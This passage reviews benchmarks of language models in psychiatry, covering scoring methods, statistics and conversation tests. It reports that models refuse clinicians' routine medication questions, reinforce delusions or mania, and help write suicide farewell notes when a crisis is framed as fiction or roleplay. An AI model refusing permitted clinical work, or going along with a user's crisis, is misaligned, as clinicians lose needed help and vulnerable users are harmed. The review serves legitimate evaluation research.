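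Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) used no reference answers in *Curbside Chatbots* because experts disagree about so many treatments. They gave 41 models 19 vignettes, each in three versions, as if written by a clinician, a relative or the patient. A model judge listed every treatment in the 35,055 responses and recorded whether the response recommended it or advised against it. When judging whether a response advised against a treatment, the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.83 and 0.84 on a chance-corrected measure). This fits the earlier evidence that model judges do best on narrow questions.

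In a separate test, 29 of the models rated long lists of treatments as initial choices, from −3 for clearly wrong to +3 for excellent. A list of the drugs named in the free answers isn't enough, because models can often recommend a drug that they don't rate as a good initial choice. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, the models recommended the antipsychotic aripiprazole in 85% of responses to clinicians, but rated it −0.3 on average, compared with +3.0 for sertraline.

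The two results are compatible. Of 293 responses that mentioned aripiprazole or risperidone, a similar drug, 291 included wording about adding it to another treatment or using it after a partial response. A scorer that ignored these conditions would mistake a sensible later treatment for a poor first choice. But the team found the conditions with a keyword search, which can't show whether they were correct. Stating in advance that a drug may be useful later is also easier than recognising when a patient has reached that point.

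The wording of the question also affects the recommendation. Lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models recommended the drug in 92% of responses to clinicians, 36% to relatives and 18% to patients. When asked specifically about medication, they recommended it in 91%, 83% and 79%. The low rates on the open question therefore can't be due to missing knowledge of the drug. Leaving it out may even be reasonable, since therapy is also an option and patients can't prescribe for themselves.

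Flathers and colleagues designed their study to describe what models recommend, so it doesn't show which advice was best. Most of their vignettes leave out past treatment, so these test recommendations for starting treatment rather than revising it.

### What a longitudinal test needs

A test of follow-up should reveal one visit at a time and make the model commit to a plan before it sees the next. The plan should specify the drug, dose, tests and date of the next visit, because "continue lithium with monitoring" is too vague to mark. *RxEval* (2026) does something similar for hospital patients in general medicine. It tests 16 models on individual prescribing decisions during a stay, including the dose and how the patient takes the drug. Its wrong options are tailored to each patient so that general knowledge isn't enough to rule them out. A psychiatric version would need to cover months,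 since antidepressants and mood stabilisers often take weeks to work.

Real records show only what happened under the treatment the patient received. If the model chooses quetiapine for the man with bipolar disorder, his file can't show how he would have responded to it. The simplest solution is to score the model's choice, tell it that the psychiatrist prescribed lithium, and continue from there. This keeps the facts real, but the model is then revising the psychiatrist's plan rather than its own. Clinicians could instead write a different continuation for each reasonable choice, which would test whether a model can abandon its own plan. But the number of continuations grows quickly, and three choices at each of four visits would produce 81 possible paths.

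Several clinicians should list the acceptable and unsafe options for each visit, using only what was known at the time. Otherwise the reference answers will reflect hindsight, as PsychBench's discharge prescriptions do. Other clinicians should also take the test, as with a test of diagnosis.

Test cases should include treatment that doesn't go to plan. A lithium level of 0.2 could mean that a patient's dose is too low or that he has stopped taking his tablets. The doctor needs to ask him before changing anything, because a higher dose could be dangerous if he starts taking them again. A test that assumes patients always follow the prescription can't check whether a model would ask.

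Testers should score changes to the plan using pairs like the two versions of week 12. If a model changes the plan in 90% of cases that require it and in 60% of those that don't, it changes treatment far too readily, but testers would miss this if they scored only the first group.

Evaluations should count unsafe decisions per patient as well as per visit. If a model makes a safe decision at 95% of visits and its errors are independent, about 26% of patients will experience at least one unsafe decision over six visits. If the errors are concentrated in a few difficult patients, the share will be smaller, but those patients may face the same danger repeatedly. The average over all visits would be the same in both cases.

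## Comparing scores across task types

GPT-5 got 87.1% of PsychiatryBench's multiple-choice questions right. Its free-text diagnoses scored 88.2, but it gave exactly the right specific disorders in only 45% of cases. It appears to reason slightly better than it recalls by the first diagnosis score, and far worse by the second. A tester therefore has to check whether the scoring produced the difference before concluding that a model knows more than it can use.

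### Scores in different units

Accuracy, similarity scores and F1 are different units, and no formula converts one into another. The table shows how much this matters, using the averages of all fifteen models:

| | Fixed options | Free text, rated by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.5% (multiple-choice questions) | 86.1 (definitions) |
| Reasoning about a case | 32.4% (specific disorders, exact match) | 83.6 (diagnosis) |

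Recall is 48 points ahead in the first column and 2.5 points ahead in the second, but neither comparison is fair. In the first column, a recall question has one right answer out of four or five options, while a diagnosis has to be chosen from well over a hundred specific disorders, and a patient can have several of them. In the second, Fouda and colleagues have the same judge compare each diagnosis with a reference answer, but rate each definition on how accurately, clearly and fully it explains the concept. The wording of those two prompts could easily account for the 2.5-point gap.

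The judge may also score answers too high, as the model judges in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* did. The inflated diagnosis scores would then hide a real gap between performance on diagnosis and on multiple-choice questions.

The closest PsychiatryBench comes to comparing reasoning and recall under the same scoring is with its extended matching items and multiple-choice questions. In an extended matching item, the model reads a short case and answers with one letter. The fifteen models averaged 81.5% on these items, slightly more than on the multiple-choice questions, even though the lists of options are longer. The comparison shows no gap between reasoning and recall, but it doesn't separate them cleanly, because many of the multiple-choice questions also describe patients.

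### What the overall average adds together

Fouda and colleagues rank the models by an overall average, with GPT-5 first at 84.5. To get that figure, they multiplied the two F1 values from the classification task by 100 and averaged them with the ten other scores, which add up to 887.0:

(887.0 + 75 + 52) / 12 = 84.5

The same calculation reproduces all fifteen published averages. Leaving out the F1 values changes the order:

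| Model | Published average | Rank | Average without F1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking mode | 84.5 | 1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking mode | 83.7 | 2 | 89.2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.4 | 5 | 84.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 6 | 86.0 | 4 |
| MedGemma | 78.5 | 7 | 81.8 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6 | 9 | 81.9 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking mode | 77.5 | 10 | 83.3 | 7 |

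The second ranking isn't the correct one either, because it leaves out the task models did worst on. A third option is to keep classification but use exact match instead of F1, which leaves GPT-5 first and moves DeepSeek-R1 up to third. Since all three rankings are defensible, we can't safely conclude from this table that GPT-5 is the best model for psychiatry.

The average also gives every task the same weight, except classification, which counts twice. One answer in the 27-item follow-up task therefore affects the average as much as fifty multiple-choice answers.

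Some of the paper's other conclusions also depend on how the scores are combined. Fouda and colleagues report that thinking mode made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash overall, but it raised the model's average by about 1.5 points when the F1 values are excluded. They also describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 in thinking mode and GPT-5 as the most consistent models, with only a small difference between their best and worst task scores. With the F1 values included, Claude in thinking mode has the widest range of all fifteen models (40 to 96.2) and MedGemma the narrowest (55 to 90). Without them, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode have the narrowest ranges. These ranges mean little because a model's best and worst scores are often in different units.

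It would be better to publish the scores for each task and leave out the overall average. A team that needs a single number for a particular use should decide on the tasks and weights before it sees any results.

### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. If the chance of a lucky guess is c, its accuracy is p = k + (1 − k)c, so:

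k = (p − c) / (1 − c)

An accuracy of 80% corresponds to answering 60% of the questions without guessing when there are two options, 73% when there are four and 78% when there are ten. Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-5's score from 87.1% to 83% or 84% on multiple-choice questions, and from 89.1% to about 88% on extended matching items. This widens the gap between the two formats from two points to four or five.

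Correcting only for random guessing can make a task look too easy when one answer is common. On the synthetic consultations in Xu and colleagues' LingxiDiagBench, Grok 4.1 Fast chose correctly among four options 47.0% of the time and gave the right first diagnostic code from twelve groups 46.5% of the time. After the correction for random guessing, these scores become 29% and 42%, so the twelve-group task looks easier. But always answering "depressive episode" would get about 35% of those codes right, and with that as the baseline, the twelve-group score falls to 18%. Testers should publish both baselines, because a model can do well on a test with many depressed patients by diagnosing depression often.

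The formula also assumes that a model either can identify the correct answer or guesses at random among all the options. If a model can identify the correct answer to 60 of 100 questions and rule out two of the four options on the rest, it will score about 80, which the formula will correct to 73. Partial knowledge of this kind is common in diagnosis, where a model may recognise a mood disorder but not identify which one.

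Similarity scores have no obvious chance level, but a tester can measure one by having the judge score each answer against the reference answer for a different patient. If these mismatched pairs average 30, a score of 84 is 77% of the way from chance to 100. Fouda and colleagues do not report doing this.

### How much of a difference could be chance

Even with the same scoring, two tasks can differ because one happened to contain easier questions. For questions marked right or wrong, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of questions. The table applies this to PsychiatryBench's task sizes, as if a model got 90% right on each:

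| Task | Items | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment follow-up | 27 | ±11.3 |
| Sequential questions | 32 | ±10.4 |
| Clinical approach | 56 | ±7.9 |
| Treatment | 258 | ±3.7 |
| Diagnosis | 467 | ±2.7 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 1,353 | ±1.6 |

The formula is only approximate for small tasks with high scores. If a model got 24 of 27 right, a method better suited to small samples gives a range of about 72% to 96% for its true accuracy.

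The difference between scores on two tasks includes the uncertainty of both scores, and most of that uncertainty comes from the task with fewer questions. The margin of error for the difference between follow-up and multiple-choice questions would be about 11 points, and adding another thousand multiple-choice questions would hardly reduce it.

The judge scores follow-up answers from 0 to 100, and such scores usually vary less than right-or-wrong marks, which have a standard deviation of 30 points when 90% are correct. If most answers get 75 or 90, the standard deviation might be 10, and the margin of error for 27 answers would shrink to about 4 points. If a few answers score near zero, the standard deviation could be 20 and the margin about 8. Fouda and colleagues don't publish the standard deviations, so readers can't tell which is closer. The margin also covers only the choice of questions,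 not the judge's errors, which don't shrink as the number of answers grows.

Comparing two models on the same questions requires a different calculation, based on how many questions only one of them answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in thinking mode got about 28 more multiple-choice questions right than GPT-5. That lead is larger than chance would explain if only one of the two was right on fewer than about 210 questions, but not if the number was 250, and the paper doesn't report it.

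The number of items behind a score is also worth checking. Fouda and colleagues evaluated models on a "selected evaluation subset" but do not state its size. In their figure, each question type's share of the items, such as 32.6% for multiple-choice questions, matches its share of the full set without the separated extended matching questions. The models therefore probably answered all the other items, although a proportional sample would produce the same percentages.

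### Does recall predict reasoning?

Ranking the models on each task avoids the problem of units. If the models that recall best also diagnose best, their ranks on the two tasks will have a correlation close to 1. If recall reveals nothing about diagnosis, it will be close to 0. These are the rank correlations, calculated from the published scores:

| Pair of tasks | All 15 models | Without MedGemma |
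|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice and free-text diagnosis | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Multiple-choice and treatment | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Multiple-choice and specific disorders (exact match) | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Multiple-choice and definitions | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Definitions and free-text diagnosis | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Free-text diagnosis and treatment | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Free-text diagnosis and specific disorders (exact match) | −0.16 | −0.02 |

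Scores on multiple-choice questions, a recall task, correlate moderately with scores on free-text diagnosis, and more strongly than with scores on definitions, the other recall task. Scores on the two diagnosis tasks don't correlate with each other. The tasks therefore don't group by recall and reasoning, which suggests that format and scoring affect the rankings at least as much as the skill a task is meant to test.

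MedGemma makes a large difference to the first row. It came second on multiple-choice questions and thirteenth on free-text diagnosis. Fouda and colleagues see it as a specialist with strong factual recall and weaker reasoning, and mention its 87.4% in "structured exams", which is its multiple-choice score. On the task called Exams it scored 69.2% and came thirteenth, and on extended matching items it came fourteenth. A model with an unusual command of psychiatric facts should have done better on both. Perhaps its training included many questions like those in the multiple-choice set, or the set itself. Either way, a high score on one of three exam tasks is weak evidence that it knows psychiatry but can't apply it.

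With only fifteen models, the correlations are rough. The correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The models also aren't independent, since two of them appear in both ordinary and thinking mode.

Other researchers have found a similar link between knowledge and diagnostic skill. *Evaluation of large language models on mental health* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge with questions from a Chinese counsellor exam and diagnosis with a separate task. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and GPT-4.1 did best on both.

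Rank correlation doesn't show whether there is a gap between task types. If every model scored 40 points lower on diagnosis than on recall, the rank correlation would still be 1. Converting scores to ranks removes the units, but it also hides any weakness that all the models share. A strong correlation is still useful for choosing which models to test further when a team can't run every task on all of them.

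Adding more kinds of task doesn't solve the problem either. *PsyEval* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested twelve models on five tasks covering knowledge, diagnosis and emotional support, and found significant room for improvement. At least one of these three skills has only a single task, so low scores on it may reflect either weakness in the skill or the difficulty of that particular task.

### Five stages of the same case

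Using the same patients for every task removes one reason scores might differ between tasks. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) did this in general medicine with 29 published teaching cases. They gave each of 21 models the case information in stages, with the model's earlier answers still in view. The questions covered the differential diagnosis, which tests to order, the final diagnosis, management, and a mixed group of other reasoning questions. Each model went through the cases three times, answering about 258 questions each time.

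Models were most accurate on final diagnosis and least accurate on differential diagnosis, a gap of 21 percentage points in Rao and colleagues' regression. The researchers conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open.

They also report a failure rate, the share of questions that a model didn't answer fully correctly. For differential diagnosis it often exceeded 80%. These are select-all-that-apply questions scored by exact match, so a model fails a question if it misjudges even one option. Suppose a question has eight options and the model judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will fail 83% of such questions. With the same accuracy, it would fail 20% of questions that need just one decision.

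The 21-point difference is harder to dismiss, because it comes from a measure that gives partial credit. But the stages differ in more than the reasoning they require. By the final diagnosis, the model has the test results, and there is usually one right answer. At the start it has less information, and experts could reasonably disagree about which diagnoses to list. Rao and colleagues didn't test any doctors, so we can't tell whether doctors' scores would show the same gap. They also left optional reasoning settings switched off, which may have lowered the scores.

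The study introduces PrIME-LLM, a combined score meant to reward balance across a model's five accuracies. To calculate it, the team plots the accuracies on the axes of a five-sided chart and divides the area they enclose by the area for a perfect model. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, while PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. The team takes the wider spread as a sign that the new score captures differences between models that overall accuracy misses.

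Most of that spread arises because the score is an area. A model with the same accuracy r on all five axes gets a score of r², so accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 become scores of 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The area also depends on which axes are adjacent. A model with three perfect scores and two of 0.5 gets 0.65 if the two weak axes are adjacent and 0.60 if they aren't. Anyone who wants to penalise uneven performance could instead report the lowest of the five scores.

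### Is the gap real?

The best evidence for a gap in scores between task types comes from experiments that keep the patient the same and change the question, such as MentalBench's single-answer instruction and the rechecks by Sarma and colleagues. Chiu and colleagues' simulated oral examinations are weaker evidence because they also tested how well models gather information.

Comparisons between tasks add little to this. In PsychiatryBench, the gap between task scores is very large under exact match and very small when the judge scores both sides of the comparison, and there is no gap between multiple-choice questions and extended matching items. Contamination adds to the uncertainty because it may raise scores on some tasks more than on others.

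Models from 2024 and 2025 are probably worse at applying psychiatric knowledge than at recalling it, but nobody has yet measured how much this lowers their scores. A claim such as "models recall 90% of psychiatry but can apply only 45% of it" has no support.

### A test that would isolate the gap

A fair test would use the same fact, the same options and the same scoring for recall and for reasoning. The tester starts with a diagnostic rule and writes three questions that depend on it:

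| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Rule | Which disorder involves the symptoms of schizophrenia for at least one month but less than six? |
| Bare facts | A patient has had the symptoms of schizophrenia for three months. Drugs, physical illness and mood disorders have been ruled out. Which disorder is it? |
| Full case | A student's flatmates describe how he began to hear voices and neglect himself in early March. It is now early June. The notes also cover his studies, sleep, family and test results. Which disorder is it? |

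All three questions have the same options (brief psychotic disorder, schizophreniform disorder, schizophrenia and schizoaffective disorder) and the same answer, schizophreniform disorder, so the chance of a lucky guess is the same. If a model does worse on the bare facts than on the rule, it has trouble applying what it knows. If it manages the bare facts but fails the full case, it has trouble finding the relevant details. Each question needs a fresh conversation, so that the rule doesn't serve as a hint for the case.

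Every rule should also have a second set of questions in which changing one detail, such as the length of the illness, changes the answer. Otherwise a model that favours schizophreniform disorder would seem able to reason.

Suppose a model answers questions on 200 rules with these results:

| | Case right | Case wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule right | 152 | 32 |
| Rule wrong | 8 | 8 |

The model got 92% of the rules right and 80% of the cases, a gap of 12 points with a margin of error of about 6. It failed 32 (17%) of the 184 cases for which it got the rule right, a more informative figure than the gap. Some of those 184 correct rule answers will be lucky guesses. A test could ask for each rule in three different wordings, with the options shuffled, and count it as known only if all three answers are right. This would reduce the chance of passing by blind guessing from 1 in 4 to 1 in 64.

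The team should then repeat the test without answer options and score every free-text answer against the same short list of accepted names. If the gap appears in both formats, the format isn't causing it.

Psychiatrists and trainees should take the test as well. If trainees score 85% on one task type and 75% on another, while the model scores 92% and 80%, the model's score has dropped by only two points more than theirs. This suggests an ordinary difference in difficulty. But the model's error rate has risen by 150%, from 8% to 20%, while the trainees' has risen by 67%, from 15% to 25%, which suggests a particular weakness in the model. The team should therefore decide which comparison to use before running the test.

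## What test scores say about behaviour with patients and users

Suppose the man with bipolar disorder writes to a chatbot during his ten days of mania. He has never felt better, he sleeps three hours a night, and he wants help with a business plan that will use all his savings. A model that can diagnose mania in a vignette might still write the plan, because he hasn't asked for a diagnosis. Exam questions can't reveal this failure because their wording makes it clear that there is something to diagnose.

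Fouda and colleagues acknowledge that PsychiatryBench doesn't systematically assess how models manage a conversation from turn to turn. A test without a conversation can't show whether a model would reinforce a user's delusion or give in when the user insists. They add that regulators and policymakers would need a much broader test, covering cultural, developmental and legal questions.

### Where models lose points in conversations

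OpenAI released a benchmark for such conversations in September 2026. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests focused on emergencies and used broad criteria fixed in advance, which left a gap in the evidence about everyday distress and difficult relationships. More than 80 licensed experts helped develop the new test. According to a machine-written news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), the experts came from 22 countries, and the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages. The users include teenagers, adults and carers, and their situations range from mild to urgent.

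The experts wrote 5,262 weighted criteria, about four per conversation. With so few, one missed criterion can change a conversation's score a lot, so the average over many conversations is more reliable than any single result.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 recent models, in 125 configurations, on 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. Most of the simulated users were at risk from suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. The configurations averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement, and the leading ones scored close to the maximum for psychological knowledge. They averaged only 79.9 for exploring risk, with scores ranging from 22.1 to 93.1. A model can therefore respond kindly and sensibly to someone who mentions suicide without finding out how much danger they are in.

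GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest on handling risk. Higher reasoning settings did not improve scores on average, and a prompt that told models to act therapeutically mainly helped the weaker ones.

The near-perfect scores for clinical judgement may mean that the criteria were too easy. Clinicians who rated the same transcript agreed on 98.2% of these scores, and the model judge matched their consensus every time. The evidence that the simulated users are realistic is also weakest for users at risk, for whom realism matters most. Vowels and colleagues compared the simulated users with real users who were not at risk, because the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded anyone who was.

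The second test, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues' *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), uses 610 conversations that clinicians selected from HealthBench, OpenAI's general medical benchmark. Twenty models each wrote one reply per conversation, and three model judges graded the replies against doctors' criteria. The top five models, led by Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, earned between 61% and 63% of the available points, which is too close to rank them. Only 19 of the conversations are mainly about suicide or self-harm, compared with 112 about mental health around pregnancy and birth, so the overall score is a poor measure of how models respond in a crisis. Flathers and colleagues warn against treating the score as evidence of safety.

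In three leading model families, the newest release scored lower than its predecessor. Claude Fable 5 was 2.9 points behind Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 was 5.9 behind Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.4 behind GPT-5.5. The newer models may have scored lower because they wrote shorter replies, which have less room to meet every criterion. But a buyer can't assume an upgrade improves these conversations. Claude Fable 5 came sixth here after leading K-Bench on risk, so the top model can differ even between two conversation tests.

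### Obvious crises and less obvious ones

Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published a larger evaluation in August 2026. The evaluation simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model variants released since May 2024. The users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were deliberately difficult cases. Transluce used language models to check the conversations for 14 behaviours, which it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

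Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users to human support more often than older ones. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 on the same test. The invented users were difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary chats.

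Models did worse when a user presented the crisis as a task. Transluce found that recent models would still help with fiction or roleplay about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user. Some also helped to write farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), replies increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour, such as advice to seek support followed by the farewell note. Such a reply would pass if testers checked only whether it mentioned a helpline. Testers should score the offer of help and the harmful content separately, so that the first doesn't cancel out the second.

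In 300 role plays designed by clinicians, Mpathic, a company that tests AI systems, similarly found that six major models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases (Axios, *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 2026). *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots spotted distress well but often failed at the basic step of referring users to help.

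Transluce tested the older models only through the developer interface (API), because the consumer apps no longer offer them. These models may have behaved differently in the apps, so the improvement the public experienced could be larger or smaller than the measured improvement. For models Transluce could test both ways, the apps were generally no safer than the API, apart from showing banners with crisis resources.

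OpenAI and Anthropic also gave Transluce anonymised information about real chats to make the invented users more realistic. The companies being tested therefore had some influence on the test. Transluce has released its transcripts, judgements and the template of its legal agreements, so outsiders can look for signs of bias.

Transluce's test conversations averaged about twenty messages, which may also be too short to show how a model treats someone it has talked to for weeks. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) found that long histories made some models more likely to go along with a delusion. Safer models used the established relationship to challenge the delusion, for example by taking responsibility for their earlier mistakes. A short test could therefore overstate the safety of the first group and understate that of the second.

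DelusionEval, from Stanford (2026), instead gives each model 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. This removes the doubt about whether the users are realistic, but 18 people can't represent everyone at risk.

### Whether the same models do well on both kinds of test

Too few models appear in both kinds of test for a reliable comparison. PsychiatryBench and HealthBench-Psych share only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Pro is ahead on both. The follow-up study by Sarma and colleagues adds a third model. The table compares its results before rechecking with the scores on mental health conversations:

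| Model | Diagnosis from vignettes, F1 | HealthBench-Psych |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 45.7% |

The three models rank in the same order, but this would happen by chance one time in six, and the gap between the top two on HealthBench-Psych is within the margin of error.

Even if exam scores correlated strongly with behaviour, a high score wouldn't show that a model behaves safely. GPT-4o got 87.3% of Hanss's exam questions right, yet it was one of the models that reinforced delusions or mania in at least 69% of Transluce's conversations. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did well on PsychiatryBench. Sword Health (2025), a digital health company, tested these three and nine other models in simulated therapy conversations and found that models struggled in every category.

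### When people use the model themselves

In February 2026, Nature Medicine published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of people using models for medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults scenarios from general medicine, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

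The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition:

| Model | Alone, given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average.

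In 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 participants left out important details at first, and only seven of those mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Across all the conversations, 34.0% of the conditions models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in participants' final answers, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

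The models' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well participants did with their help. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated users, the models scored better, but those scores were only weakly correlated with the results for real people. K-Bench and Transluce also rely on simulated users. Transluce's information from real chats may make its simulated users more lifelike, but only a comparison with real people could show whether they are lifelike enough.

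The study didn't cover psychiatry, the participants were acting, and all three models are now old. A current model might ask for the missing details. But psychiatric patients may be even less able to supply them, since someone who is manic may feel well.

### Knowledge tests as a minimum requirement

A model has to know that taking sertraline soon after phenelzine is dangerous before it can warn anyone. This is the best argument for requiring a knowledge test. Such tests are cheap to run, anyone with the questions can repeat them, and they can reveal a bad model early. GPT-3.5 answered only 58.0% of Hanss's questions correctly and came last of twenty models on HealthBench-Psych, with 17.6%. But the requirement would exclude few current products, since the leading models now do well on psychiatry exams.

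The argument against relying on these tests is that a high score can be mistaken for a qualification. A trainee psychiatrist who scores 90% in an exam has also seen patients under supervision, which the examiners take for granted, but a model with the same score may have no comparable record. The Stanford AI Lab argues that exam-style benchmarks mostly test factual recall and can miss the ambiguity of real decisions, particularly in mental health.

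Buyers may have little information beyond published test scores. Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mindbench.ai* that most mental health apps avoid regulation by being labelled as wellness tools. Many companies now do the same with chatbots, offering "therapy" but denying in the small print that they provide a clinical service. The tests behind the published scores may also include little psychiatry, which makes up only 5% to 15% of the questions in MedQA.

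Using only the psychiatric items doesn't necessarily change a model's score much. GPT-4.1 scored 48.3% on HealthBench-Psych when it graded its own answers, close to the 48% OpenAI had reported for the whole of HealthBench. The more serious problem is that people treat tests of a model's answers as if they measured its behaviour. A regulator could avoid this by setting a pass mark for knowledge and giving no credit for scores above it. Products that pass would then have to compete on tests of behaviour.

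### MindBench.ai

Dwyer and colleagues designed MindBench.ai, a public website, to put several kinds of evidence in one place. They built it with the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American organisation for patients and families. The site has a profile of each product and tests of the underlying model's performance.

The technical profile has 107 questions, 48 of them from the team's earlier database of mental health apps and 59 written for language models. They cover topics like how long a company keeps conversations, who can see them and how much the model remembers. Each answer is a number or a yes or no, which makes products easy to compare. The site profiles the model and the product separately, because two companies can build very different services on the same model. A second profile uses personality questionnaires to describe a model's conversational style, including whether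 it tends to agree too readily.

To test performance, MindBench.ai uses the format of the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, in which the model rates possible replies to a client. In one item, the client has thoughts too terrible to tell anyone. One helper answers that the client can talk to them because they are a trained professional, a reply that experts rated −2.14 on average. Another helper reflects the client's fear that other people would be shocked, and experts rated that reply +2.14. A model that rated the replies +1 and +2 would recognise the good reply, with an error of only 0.14 points, but would miss that the first one is bad, with an error of 3.14.

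This format keeps information that a right-or-wrong mark would lose, including how much the experts disagreed. But rating a reply is different from writing one, so a model could correctly give the professional's reassurance a low score and then use much the same words with a real user.

The site's testers also analyse the model's reasoning. They ask it to explain each rating before giving it, and they leave out facts, add distracting ones or change a detail to see how its reasoning changes. This can show when the model reached a right answer for a bad reason. But the explanation may not match how the model reached its rating, so changing the case gives better evidence than reading the explanation.

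MindBench.ai improves on a single exam score mainly by showing facts about privacy and memory next to clinical performance. Its ratings don't involve a conversation, so a buyer would still need results from tests like K-Bench or Transluce's.

### What to test for each use

A model that tutors students for exams mainly needs knowledge, so recall tests measure something close to its real job. The questions should be new and follow the exam's current guidelines. Testers should have simulated students insist on a wrong answer, because a tutor that gives in will teach the mistake. The main trial should give some students the tutor and others their usual books, then compare their scores on an exam that neither group has seen. The tutor also needs a basic check for crises, since a student may mention suicidal thoughts while studying the topic.

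Testers should check an aid for clinicians on diagnosis and treatment using realistic records, including incomplete ones like those in Safe-Psych where the right response is to hold back. They should count refusals as well as dangerous suggestions. In HealthBench-Psych, Claude Opus 5 refused in ten of the 610 conversations, mostly on questions about psychiatric drugs and requests written as if by clinicians, which such an aid has to handle. Clinicians should then work on cases with and without the aid, and some of its answers should be deliberately wrong. If clinicians accept those answers, their supervision offers less protection than the developer may assume.

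A public chatbot needs psychiatric knowledge, but knowledge alone is not enough. VERA-MH, by Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), is a reasonable start on suicide risk, but a public service also has to handle psychosis, mania, domestic violence and ordinary unhappiness. Testers should use the finished product, with its instructions, memory and warnings. They should include long histories, roleplay and requests for practical help, and repeat all the tests after each update.

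Trials with real people have to follow, as Bean and colleagues recommend. They could begin with volunteers who are not in crisis, while clinicians monitor the conversations and can step in. They should measure what people do afterwards, such as whether someone in danger contacts a service, as well as the chatbot's replies.

Monitoring has to continue after release, because no test of practical size can rule out rare failures. If a chatbot gives no dangerous reply in 200 test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. A service with 10,000 similar conversations a week could then have 150 with a dangerous reply.
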